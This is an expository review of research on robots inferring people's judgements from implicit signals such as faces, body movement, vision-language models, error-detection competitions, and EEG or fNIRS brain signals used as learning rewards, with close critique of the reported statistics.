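Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers of mobile robots prioritize tracking people's positions accurately over analyzing their faces in detail. This is sound advice for a robot that guides people, since the person following it is often partly hidden. It doesn't apply to a robot photographer or tutor, because users sit still facing the robot, so their faces are fully visible and their positions reveal almost nothing.

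### A causal model without faces

A model with even less information has since done better on the warehouse data. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues describe this model, a causal Bayesian network, in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each effect given its causes. The researchers drew the arrows themselves and estimated the probabilities from the data.

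In their diagram, four things about the robot's motion affect how competent it seems: how far it was facing away from its destination at the start, how much it turned in total, whether it turned towards or away from the destination, and whether it got closer. The model doesn't include facial data, a map or pedestrians. It does include the follower's distance from the robot, which it treats as an effect of the follower's opinion, so its predictions may partly rely on that one bodily reaction.

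On people left out of training, the network's F1 was 0.777 for competence and 0.751 for intentions. A random forest given facial and navigation data scored 0.73 and 0.707. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because here a rating of 3 counted as low. The researchers don't report whether the difference between the two models is statistically significant, and they chose the network's settings using the same 60 people. Still, the network used no facial data and did at least about as well as the forest.

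The faces may still have contained useful information. The two models differ in design as well as in their inputs, and a forest trained on dozens of facial measurements from a small dataset can fit chance correlations. Adding one or two facial variables to the causal network would be a fairer test. For example, a frown that begins when the robot turns away could be modeled as an effect of perceived competence, like the follower's distance, by adding one arrow to the network.

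When the network predicts that people will find the robot incompetent, a search looks for the smallest change in the robot's motion that would give at least a 90% chance of a high rating. In an online study, Diehl and colleagues showed 80 people overhead videos of the original and altered motions. Average perceived competence rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5 where the network had correctly predicted a low rating, and from 2.69 to 3.42 where it had wrongly predicted one. The altered robot didn't need feedback from the person it was guiding, because heading for the destination is an improvement for nearly everyone.

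The viewers guessed what a follower would think, and the follower in the video didn't respond to the robot's new route. In one of the 20 scenarios, the altered robot headed towards a wall because the model didn't account for walls. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) has since used a causal model to adapt a real robot's behaviour as it drives. According to that paper, earlier work mainly predicted perceived competence and didn't use it to guide the robot during an interaction.

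*STARS* also predicts the warehouse ratings from motion. It represents the robot and the people around it as points in a network and describes how each moves relative to the others. The software first learns, without using ratings, to compress and reconstruct these movements. The researchers then train a simple linear model to predict ratings from the compressed version, and they report results highly competitive with other methods. Because the input includes the followers' movements, this too is evidence that ratings can be predicted without seeing faces, but it doesn't show that they can be predicted without reactions.

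### Players who disagree about the same teammate

The best evidence that facial reactions help predict preferences comes from a task in which everyone saw the same two behaviours but people disagreed about which was better. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded people through their webcams while they played Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled teammate. In one game, the teammate came over to help twice while it still had enemies on its own side of the screen. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own side. Of the 194 players whose data the researchers used, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

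The teammate's strategy can't explain why one player preferred early help and another late help, because both players experienced both strategies. The best guess based on strategy alone is that everyone prefers the late helper. This is right for 60% of players, but its average F1 is 0.25, because it scores 0.75 for the group that prefers the late helper and 0 for the other two groups. Guessing at random in proportion to the sizes of the three groups scores 0.33.

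The researchers trained four kinds of model on players' survey answers about each game, then added 59 measurements per game of their facial movements, gaze and head position. Finally, they added information about what had happened in the game, about the player (such as age and personality), or both. These are the best F1 scores for each model:

| Model | Survey | Survey and reactions | Survey, reactions and other data |
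|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Reactions improved three models and made the fourth worse. These gains are more impressive than they look, because the survey asked players directly whether they had liked the teammate's behaviour and found it annoying, so one would expect their faces to add little. Reactions may help because people adjust their answers out of politeness, or forget how irritated they were during the game.

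The gains may also be partly luck. Candon and colleagues tried the survey answers in four versions and the reactions in twenty, and reported the best result for each model. If they tried every combination, each model had four chances at a high score with the survey alone and eighty with reactions added. A few predictions can change the score noticeably, because the 28 players without a preference count for a third of it. If a model puts 20 players in that category, getting five more of them right raises the overall F1 by about 0.07 through that category alone, which is more than any of the gains from adding reactions. The researchers could have avoided this problem by choosing the best version on some of the players and measuring its accuracy on the rest.

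The study also can't show whether reactions improve on predictions from the situation alone, because no model received the survey answers and the game data without the reactions. The game data clearly helped the model whose score rose from 0.56 to 0.60, but they might have produced the same score without any faces. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) presents the study again with the same sets of inputs, so the question is still open. No model used reactions alone either, so Candon's remark to AIhub that players' faces predicted their preferences fairly well is based on models that also had the survey answers.

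Another analysis suggests that the faces carried information of their own. The researchers trained a random forest on all the inputs and ranked them by how much they helped it to sort the players. The top three were survey answers about how much players liked the teammate, how annoying they found it and how competent it seemed. The next two were combinations of facial measurements, including blinking, raised eyebrows and lowered lip corners. The most useful piece of game data ranked seventh. However, the researchers trained the forest on all 194 players, so the inputs that helped it to sort those players may not help with new ones.

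Game data could help a model tell annoyance at the teammate from annoyance at losing a life, even if neither facial reactions nor game data predicted ratings well alone. Comparing a model that uses only reactions with one that uses only game data would miss this. A complete test would evaluate four models on people left out of training, with one using neither input, one using only reactions, one using only game data, and one using both. If reactions and context depend on each other, the model with both inputs should improve on the model with neither by more than the sum of the gains from each input alone.

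### Asking a general AI model

The models described so far learned from ratings that took a lot of work to collect. General AI models have already learned from enormous amounts of text and images, so they may need far fewer examples. In *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models could predict people's ratings of a robot from a few rated examples in the prompt. To do this, they added real-world encounters to SEAN TOGETHER.

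A robot could also use this method to make more personal predictions, by putting a person's first few ratings in the prompt so that the model can account for how harshly or generously that person rates. Three or four ratings might provide some of the information that a reaction model learns from faces, so any test of faces should include a version in which the model gets those ratings but no view of the person.

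Lists of coordinates are an awkward input for a language model. *STARS* cites evidence that language models, and vision-language models that also accept images, struggle with continuous movement and precise timing, although some are good at judging social situations. Video avoids the need to describe people's movements in numbers. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot approached people so that they could throw away their rubbish. When someone seemed to shift their gaze, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to interpret the person's body language from the video. They had it analyse each video five times independently, because a single answer can be unreliable.

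The prompt in that study also described the situation: the robot was there to collect rubbish, the camera was on the robot, and some of the person's apparent movement came from the robot turning. Including this was sensible, because a person who leans away from an approaching robot looks much like a person who stands still while the camera turns. But it means the model's correct answers could come from the description, the body language or both.

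*HRIBench* (2025) tests some of the necessary skills separately. It has 200 questions in each of five areas, including understanding gestures, posture, pointing and gaze. Two of the researchers acted out these cues in front of robots and another person, and a model has to recognise the cue and whom it was meant for. That skill would be useful in the hallway with the coffee robot, where friends and phones caused many of the smiles. But a scripted gesture is deliberate and usually clear, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can interpret the half-smile of someone who isn't trying to communicate.

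General models make the missing comparison much easier to run. A researcher could give a vision-language model a clip of Shutter and its subject, ask it to predict the subject's rating, and then ask again with the subject blurred out. Neither version would need any training. The blurred clip would still show that the robot looked away just before taking the picture, so the model could predict a low rating for proficiency. To predict the entertainment rating, it would have to guess whether this subject was likely to laugh.

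## Do reactions show when a robot has made a mistake?

A robot that drops a box has made a mistake whatever anyone thinks of it, so researchers can compare people's reactions with the drop itself instead of with ratings, which rely on people remembering and reporting their opinions. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) staged such a mistake in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* to test whether software could detect it from people's faces alone.

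### A dropped box

Twenty-three people taught a robot arm to unpack pasta from a crate by guiding it with their hands. The arm then unpacked one box correctly and dropped the second. The researchers had programmed every movement in advance, but participants thought they were watching the result of their own teaching. The experimenter left the room because people show more reactions when an experimenter is present.

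On average, faces began to change half a second after the error was clear and took almost 12 seconds to return to normal. Of the 17 facial action units the researchers measured, 16 differed significantly in intensity between these reactions and the rest of the recording. The exception was lowering the brows, the main movement in a frown, so a program that looked only for frowns would probably have been bad at recognizing these reactions.

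Three times a second, the detector uses a small neural network to classify the face as reacting to an error or not, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then adds up the confidence of the "error" classifications over the last 11 steps, or 3.67 seconds, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 6. At a confidence of 0.9, that takes seven "error" classifications. This filters out twitches but means waiting at least two seconds. The typical delay between error and alarm was 3.25 seconds, mostly because of this wait.

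When Stiber and colleagues tested the detector on people left out of training, it missed no errors and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. These figures cover 19 of the 23 participants. They exclude two people whose faces showed nothing when the box fell and two who kept reacting to ordinary movements of the arm. In a separate test on these four, the detector missed the error for both people who showed no reaction and raised two false alarms for each of the other two. It therefore caught at most 21 of the 23 drops, or 91%. Both people who showed no reaction said afterwards that they had seen the error, so a brain response might have revealed that they had noticed.

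The researchers then tested the detector on five new people, who taught the arm to sort pipes and joints into bins. It missed 4 of 15 errors and raised 0.40 false alarms per trial. Its overall delay in detecting errors was 5.98 seconds, but this was about 2 seconds for physical errors, such as hitting a bin, and more than 8 seconds when the arm failed to pick up an object. Some participants reacted before an error was complete because they could see the arm going wrong, and in at least one case the detector also raised the alarm before the error was complete. Training the detector on one trial from each person cut the delay by 0.74 seconds.

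All the false alarms came from reactions to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. Some people looked relieved when the arm succeeded after an earlier failure. The detector picks up large changes from a person's usual expression, and relief changes a face as much as dismay does.

### Asking before acting

A robot can deal with false alarms by asking the user whether something is wrong. In a later experiment, described in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot that did this live. If the user's face or a remark suggested an error, and the arm had moved within the last three seconds, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" It apologised and corrected itself only if the user confirmed the error. Users could also report an error directly at any time.

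Twenty-eight people built a bench with the robot and then had it pack objects into boxes. The robot asked half of them questions and only listened for reports from the other half.

| | Robot that asked | Robot that only listened |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, bench | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected, packing | 100% | 91.7% |
| Delay, bench | 8.98 s | 11.22 s |
| Delay, packing | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |

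Reactions triggered 38.5% of the first robot's detections in the bench task and 53.8% in the packing task. Spoken reports triggered the rest. Some of the reactions were remarks such as "you missed it", so facial expressions alone led to only about 23% of detections in the bench task and 46% in the packing task. The packing result is encouraging because the detector was not trained on any packing task.

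Reading reactions hardly raised the number of errors detected, because people reported nearly all of them anyway. The main benefit was speed. Part of it came from reading reactions, and part from people reporting errors sooner to the robot that asked questions, perhaps because it seemed interested. In the packing task, detections from reactions took 5.44 seconds on average and spoken reports took 4.04 seconds, but the difference was not significant.

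Stiber and colleagues measured delay and the share of errors detected, but not how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. Participants generally liked the questions, at least over a session of less than an hour. One participant had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable criticising it. Users like these may not report errors, so their reactions may be the only sign of a mistake that the robot gets.

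### A coffee robot in a hallway

In these experiments, people were alone with a robot and had little reason to look elsewhere. Stiber and colleagues ran a harder test with the hallway coffee robot, which operated six hours a day for about three weeks. Customers ordered coffee or hot chocolate on a touchscreen and watched the robot load a capsule, place a cup, press the button and deliver the drink. At random, the robot made one of four planned errors, such as leaving out the capsule, and then corrected itself so that customers got what they had paid for. It also made unplanned errors, which it did not correct.

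Forty-nine people took part in the 39 interactions, of which 26 involved one person and 13 involved a group of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors in 25 of the interactions and none in the other 14.

People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, or 97.67%. This looks as good as the laboratory results, but it is a much weaker finding. It counts any response, from a smile to grabbing a cup for the robot, however late it came. The coders who identified the reactions could also see what the robot had done wrong, whereas a robot would have to work backwards from the reaction. Many of the same behaviours were common when nothing had gone wrong:

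| Behaviour | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

Shock, grimacing and freezing seem to be good signs of an error, but any one customer's face showed none of them after most errors. Helping the robot by hand was common and specific to errors, though it is the least useful reaction to detect, because by then the customer is already dealing with the problem.

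The robot failed to recover immediately from 22 of its errors, and 14 of these drew further reactions as their effects appeared. In one case, it dropped a capsule, made the loading movements without it and brewed plain hot water. The first response was "Oh no", and later someone explained that nothing would brew without a capsule. Later reactions like this are easier to interpret but harder to match to the action that caused them. A robot that attributed a customer's disappointment to its most recent action would learn not to press the button, when the actual mistake was dropping the capsule.

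In 13 interactions, the robot made more than one error. Customers stepped in to help in nine of these and disengaged in six, by looking at their phones, reading the consent form or walking away. A customer who has disengaged may not react to the robot's next mistake.

Groups spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with about 3 for customers on their own. Groups commented informatively on 96% of errors, for example by saying what had happened or why, while customers on their own did so for 15%. But groups also produced 4.18 irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.10 for lone customers. Members of a group also react to one another, so if one person laughs at a spilled drink and two friends join in, the robot should not count this as three separate opinions.

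Seven people came back, some several times. Five stopped filming the robot on later visits, and three paid it less attention. Three who had seen it fail reacted when it later got the same step right. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. These reactions resemble the laboratory false alarms. To interpret them, a robot would need a record of what each customer had seen it do.

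### How much should a robot infer from a smile?

Bayes' rule shows how much a reaction should change the robot's estimate that it has made an error:

P(error | reaction) = P(reaction | error) × P(error) / P(reaction)

P(reaction) is the overall chance of the reaction, with or without an error. Suppose that the robot has made an error at 10% of the moments when it checks its customer, and treat the percentages in the table as probabilities. For a smile, this gives

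0.60 × 0.10 / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.62 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.618 = 0.097

The estimate barely moves from 10%, because people smiled about as often without an error. For a shocked expression, it rises to

0.23 × 0.10 / (0.23 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) = 0.023 / 0.05 = 0.46

The same rule shows why a 97.67% reaction rate to errors is not enough to identify them reliably. If customers also reacted at half of the moments without an error, seeing a reaction would raise the estimated chance of an error only to 18%. A robot that stopped at every reaction would catch nearly all its errors, but more than four in five stops would be unnecessary. If it stopped only for shocked expressions, about half its stops would be justified, but it would miss 77% of its errors.

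These calculations are only illustrations, because the first column of the table counts errors and the second counts whole interactions, which lasted more than five minutes on average. The chance of a smile in any few seconds must be much lower than 62%, so smiles may be better evidence than the example suggests. The same applies to shock, but its 3% comes from a single interaction, and a second interaction with shock would have lowered the result from 46% to 33%. To estimate the actual probabilities, researchers would have to divide the recordings into short windows of equal length and count the reactions in windows with and without errors.

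### When success is the surprise

The same expression can indicate an error in one place and success in another. *RFM-HRI* has data from 41 people, 12 of them healthcare workers, who retrieved items from a crash cart, a hospital trolley of emergency supplies. The cart told them which drawer to open and lit up that drawer. An operator, who claimed only to be supervising, controlled the cart and made it fail in four ways. It told people to open "the drawer" without specifying which one (a speech failure), sent them to the wrong drawer (search), said it hadn't understood them (comprehension), or waited three seconds before answering (timing).

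Most participants made one attempt with each failure and one without any, in random order. They later chose the main emotion they had felt during each attempt:

| What happened | Attempts | Confusion | Annoyance | Frustration | Surprise or relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech failure | 48 | 35% | 19% | 13% | 13% |
| Search failure | 43 | 37% | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Comprehension failure | 42 | 26% | 26% | 24% | 10% |
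| Timing failure | 40 | 28% | 25% | 30% | 8% |
| Success | 41 | 10% | 7% | 5% | 54% |

Vague or wrong directions mostly confused people, while delays were more likely to frustrate them. The rows are approximate because 25 of the 214 attempts involved more than one condition, but emotions still differed significantly between conditions when the researchers excluded those attempts. Ratings of unpleasantness varied much less between types of failure. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most unpleasant, the median was 4 for every type of failure and 1 for success. If faces follow these feelings, it should be easier for a robot to detect a failure than to identify its type.

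Surprise was the main emotion in 21 attempts, and 12 of those were successes. Perhaps people had come to expect failure, since the cart failed in about four out of five attempts. The hallway robot worked properly most of the time, so surprise usually meant that something had gone wrong. A detector trained on reactions to the hallway robot could therefore mistake some of the cart's successes for errors. Confusion was the main emotion in 45% of first attempts but became less common during the session, while frustration increased.

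People reported these emotions themselves, and surprise doesn't always show on the face. The dataset also contains facial measurements for each attempt, so researchers could check whether the same differences appear in those measurements.

### A competition to detect ruptures

Small studies with different robots are hard to compare, so researchers started ERR@HRI, a series of competitions in which teams train models on the same recordings and organisers test the models on people left out of training. The first edition, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used recordings of a robot coach that led positive psychology exercises at a workplace over four weeks. The dataset contains almost 12 hours of recordings from 89 sessions with 23 employees.

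Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting or not responding, and when the user seemed awkward, for example confused or uncomfortable. A third label, interaction rupture, applied when either or both occurred. Teams received measurements of faces, voices and posture, but not the videos.

The organisers ranked entries on accuracy together with macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The table compares the organisers' baseline and the third-placed entry with a program that always answers "nothing wrong". *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024) describes the third-placed entry. Each cell gives accuracy followed by macro F1. The scores for the constant answer follow from the share of the test recordings that each label covered.

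| Label | Share of test time | Always "nothing wrong" | Baseline | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistake | 17% | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| User awkwardness | 23% | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.45 |
| Interaction rupture | 34% | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.42 |

The third-placed entry was more accurate than the baseline on mistakes and awkwardness, but mainly because it rarely detected either. Its scores nearly match those of the program that never raises an alarm. Pramanick and Rossi themselves warn that accuracy is misleading when most of the recording contains no error. Spitale and colleagues describe their baseline as only slightly above chance.

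*A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI* presents the winning entry, which combines several fast classifiers for data that change over time. It relied heavily on information about who spoke when, and adding posture data worsened its performance. Many of the coach's mistakes were interruptions and silences, which the timing of speech can reveal directly. A robot could detect an interruption from overlapping speech, for example, without interpreting how the person reacted.

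### Whose error is it?

In the second edition, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) distinguished two meanings of "error" in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*. An error from the system's perspective is a departure from how the designers meant the robot to behave, while an error from the user's perspective is a departure from what the user expected. The coffee robot's tight grip on the cup was an error only from the customer's perspective. If a robot fails to answer a question the user no longer cares about, that may be an error only from the system's perspective.

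The data were almost 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both running on large language models. For example, people planned a trip or discussed capital punishment. Two coders found 414 errors from the system's perspective and 224 from the user's.

Coders, rather than the users themselves, decided what counted as an error from the user's perspective. They marked one when the user interrupted, in words or otherwise, in a way that seemed meant to correct the robot. They did not count a useless answer that the user silently put up with. A model that predicts these labels well has therefore learned to detect corrective interruptions, which may not be the same as dissatisfaction.

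Cao and colleagues trained a random forest as the baseline and ran it on 20 sessions with five new people, as if the conversations were happening live:

| Perspective | Errors detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 39.5% | 163 | 0.24 |
| User | 29.0% | 97 | 0.13 |

These figures imply that about five in six alarms were false from the system's perspective, and about eleven in twelve from the user's. (The paper also gives an F1 of 0.29 for the user's perspective, but only 0.13 fits the other figures.) The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing results on the test sessions. When they scored the model on separate three-second windows, it was 97% accurate from the user's perspective, but a program that never raised an alarm would have done about as well, because only about 3% of windows contained an error from that perspective.

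Two teams entered both parts of the competition and beat the baselines, but Cao and colleagues do not report by how much.

### Watching a failure and seeing it coming

The third edition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), released webcam videos instead of measurements, so that teams could train models directly on people's faces. The viewers recorded themselves at home or elsewhere, and the light and camera angles varied.

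In the Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) dataset, 45 people watched 46 short videos. A robot or a person failed at something in 40 of them, and nothing went wrong in the other six. The baseline, a neural network for images, had to tell from a viewer's face which kind of video was playing. Its macro F1 was 0.502, the average of 0.892 for failure videos and 0.113 for the others. Always answering "failure" would score 0.46, because 87% of the test clips showed failures. The baseline's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across the two categories, was 0.504, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

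On average, the baseline first detected a failure when 8.8% of the clip had passed. But a model that predicts "failure" for almost everything will be right early, whatever the viewer's face is doing. The imbalance is also the reverse of what most useful robots would encounter, since they should succeed far more often than they fail. A detector that can't recognise an uneventful video would constantly interrupt such a robot.

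In the other dataset, Bad Idea, 29 people watched 30 videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or poorly. A baseline model then used about two seconds of video of the viewer's face to classify which prediction the viewer had made. Its AUC was 0.564, which means that a randomly chosen reaction from someone who expected a bad outcome scored higher than one from someone who expected a good outcome about 56% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The two predictions were fairly evenly balanced, so this weak result is easier to interpret than the one for BAD.

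Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models. Each of the three beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition, but Parreira and colleagues do not report the scores.

The standard in Bad Idea is the viewer's own forecast, so the task compares faces with self-reports and not with actual errors. If a viewer wrongly expects a robot to drop a glass and looks worried, the model is right to answer "poorly" even though the glass is safe. A robot that wanted to stop before making a mistake would need the viewer to be right and the model to read the viewer correctly. Suppose that forecasts are right 70% of the time and that a model reads them correctly 57% of the time, which is the baseline's balanced accuracy. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model's answer will match the outcome when both are right or both are wrong:

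0.70 × 0.57 + 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.53

The robot would do barely better than tossing a coin, and most of the loss would come from reading the face.

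## Do brain signals follow a person's judgement more closely than faces do?

The main argument for using brain signals as implicit feedback is that people can keep a straight face more easily than they can suppress the brain's response to a mistake. Two people, for example, kept a straight face when the robot arm dropped the pasta. The argument remains mostly untested, because nearly all researchers have compared brain signals with mistakes they staged themselves, and hardly any have asked the same people what they thought of the robot.

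### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the tiny voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. An error-related potential is a brief change in these voltages after a person notices a mistake. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) lists several kinds, including responses to one's own mistakes and to mistakes by another person or a machine. A robot that learns from someone watching it needs the response to a machine's mistakes.

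Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) recorded this response in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, in an experiment with NAO, a small humanoid robot that crouched in front of a screen. In each trial, a square appeared at the left, right or top of the screen, the participant pressed the matching arrow key, and the robot turned its head. It turned the wrong way in about a third of the 500 trials.

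Compared with a correct turn, a wrong turn was followed on average by a dip in voltage about 200 milliseconds after the head began to move, a peak at about 300 and another rise at about 500. Faces began to change only half a second after the pasta box error became clear, so a brain response can be easier to match to the action that caused it.

The averages make the response look clearer than it is. Even at the most informative moment, whether the turn was right or wrong explained only about 4% of the variation in voltage at an electrode on top of the head. A learning robot can't average hundreds of responses to the same head turn, so its software has to detect the pattern in a single noisy response.

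### From a brain response to a reward

A decoder is a program that estimates from a short stretch of EEG whether the person has just noticed a mistake. Researchers calibrate it on examples labelled "correct" or "mistake". The labels come from the experimenter, who knows which way the head should have turned.

Ehrlich and Cheng averaged the voltage at 27 electrodes over nine overlapping windows between 100 and 600 milliseconds after each turn began, which gave 243 numbers per turn. A decoder then learned how much weight to give each number. They calibrated a separate decoder for each of 11 people, using nine tenths of that person's trials, and tested it on the rest.

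The decoders were right 69.0% of the time on average, and identified 66.1% of the wrong turns and 70.6% of the correct ones. Accuracy was 90.6% in an otherwise identical task with a moving cursor instead of a robot, so results from simple screen experiments may not carry over to robots.

Even 69% may be too high, because the decoder could have relied partly on people's responses to colour. A green or red frame appeared around the square about a third of a second after the head began to turn, to show whether the turn was correct. However, the clearest difference in the averages came before the frame appeared.

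Some decoders give a probability p that the person noticed a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, convert it into a reward like this:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The task reward comes from the simulator, and α (alpha) sets how much the brain signal counts. The brain signal adds nothing when the decoder is uncertain (p = 0.5) and adds a bonus or a penalty when it is confident. An earlier paper from Kim's team, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used 1 − p instead, so the signal added 0 rather than a penalty even when the decoder was certain of a mistake.

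Suppose a robot makes 100 moves, 20 of them wrong, and its decoder is as accurate as Ehrlich and Cheng's. The decoder will flag as wrong about 13 of the 20 wrong moves and about 24 of the 80 good ones, so almost two thirds of the penalties will fall on good moves. If p is 0.8 for a flagged move and 0.2 otherwise, then with α = 0.3 each flagged move earns −0.09 and every other move earns +0.09.

The robot can still learn from this, because good moves earn about +0.04 on average and bad ones about −0.03, a difference that becomes clear if it tries the same moves often enough. This works only if the decoder's mistakes are random. If the decoder always misclassifies the response to a sudden but correct movement, more practice will only teach the robot to avoid that movement.

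### A robot arm that nobody watched

In the earlier of the two experiments, a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The researchers trained it in three ways. With the sparse reward, it earned points only for finishing the task and lost points for collisions. The dense reward added points for staying close to an ideal path. The brain-derived reward added the decoder's output to the sparse reward instead. These were the success rates:

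| Training steps | Sparse reward | Brain-derived reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 50,000–100,000 | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| 100,000–150,000 | 0% | 39% | 54% |

The paper overstates the similarity between the brain-derived and dense rewards by calling them comparable, since the arm succeeded over a quarter less often with the brain-derived reward than with the dense one. But the arm hardly ever succeeded with the sparse reward alone, so the brain-derived reward appears to have helped a lot.

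However, the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a NAO robot turn its head years earlier, in Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, and nobody watched the arm. The researchers trained each decoder on 11 people, tested it on the twelfth, and then ran that person's recordings through it while the arm learned.

Most of these decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, which is surprisingly good, given that Ehrlich and Cheng averaged 69% with decoders calibrated on each person's own data. Kim's team used a neural network and a longer, two-second stretch of EEG that included the whole response to the red or green frame. Always answering "correct" would have been right for about 65% of the head turns.

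Neither paper explains how the researchers chose which brain recording to play after each movement of the arm. If they played a recording of a response to a mistake whenever the arm did something wrong, then a rule in the simulator determined which movements were wrong, and the recordings only made that feedback less reliable. If they played the recordings in their original order, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's movements, and something else must explain why the arm improved. The researchers could have settled this by also training the arm with shuffled recordings.

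The paper attributes the arm's longer routes to people's implicit preference for keeping clear of obstacles. But the people in the recordings never saw any obstacles, so their brain activity can't have reflected a preference about how closely the arm should pass one.

The second experiment used the same recordings and a similar task, with longer training. The arm succeeded 22% of the time with the sparse reward, 37% when the weight α was 0.3 and 14% when it was 0.5. In the first experiment, the best weight was 0.7, the highest tried. The two experiments used different formulas, so their weights aren't strictly comparable, but a suitable weight is evidently hard to know in advance. Success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 0.4, so some of the differences between weights may be due to chance. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural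 Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the first experiment again with the same results, so it isn't a replication.

### Live feedback from a poor decoder

Robots can learn from live brain signals. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals* (2017), a robot sorting objects changed its choice when an observer's EEG indicated a mistake. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017) used error-related potentials as rewards for robots learning what people's gestures meant. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to games in *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback* (2020).

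In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) compared live brain feedback with key presses. Six people watched a simulated arm move a block towards a target. Three gave feedback through EEG and the other three pressed keys for "correct" and "incorrect". A program used 1,000 pieces of feedback per person to learn which movements were likely to get approval. The arm then learned the task from a sparse reward, trying the program's suggestions at first and gradually relying more on its own experience.

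The researchers scored the arm from 0 to 1 based on success and the length of the route. Without human feedback, the arm scored 0.23. With key presses, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65, depending on the person. With brain signals, it scored 0.59, 0.33 and 0.60.

The highest of the three brain-based scores came from the person with the worst decoder. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the other two. The researchers estimated each AUC from only about 60 movements, so this decoder may have been more accurate than its AUC suggests. Poor suggestions may also have been enough to help the arm explore. When the researchers reversed 30% of the key presses, two of the three arms scored slightly higher than with accurate presses. A robot that learns well is therefore weak evidence that its decoder identifies the person's judgements accurately.

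### Measuring blood instead of voltage

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes about five to seven seconds to respond. It is therefore better for measuring judgements of a longer stretch of behaviour than reactions to a single quick movement.

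In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded brain signals from 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the machine performed well until a random point and badly for the rest of the attempt. For example, the arm would start moving smoothly to the wrong place, or jerk about and drop its block.

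The researchers trained models to tell good from bad performance, and also to distinguish three levels (good, poor and worst). Averaged over watching and controlling, the F1 scores were 0.67 for two levels and 0.46 for three. Those models had trained on other data from the same people. For the tasks in which people only watched, the scores fell sharply with new people:

| Task | Levels | Same people | New people | New people, after calibration |
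|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 2 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Flappy Bird | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Robot arm | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Lunar lander | 3 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Flappy Bird | 3 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Guessing would score 0.50 for two levels and 0.33 for three, so the models were close to useless for new people. Calibrating them on a fifth of each new person's data helped a little.

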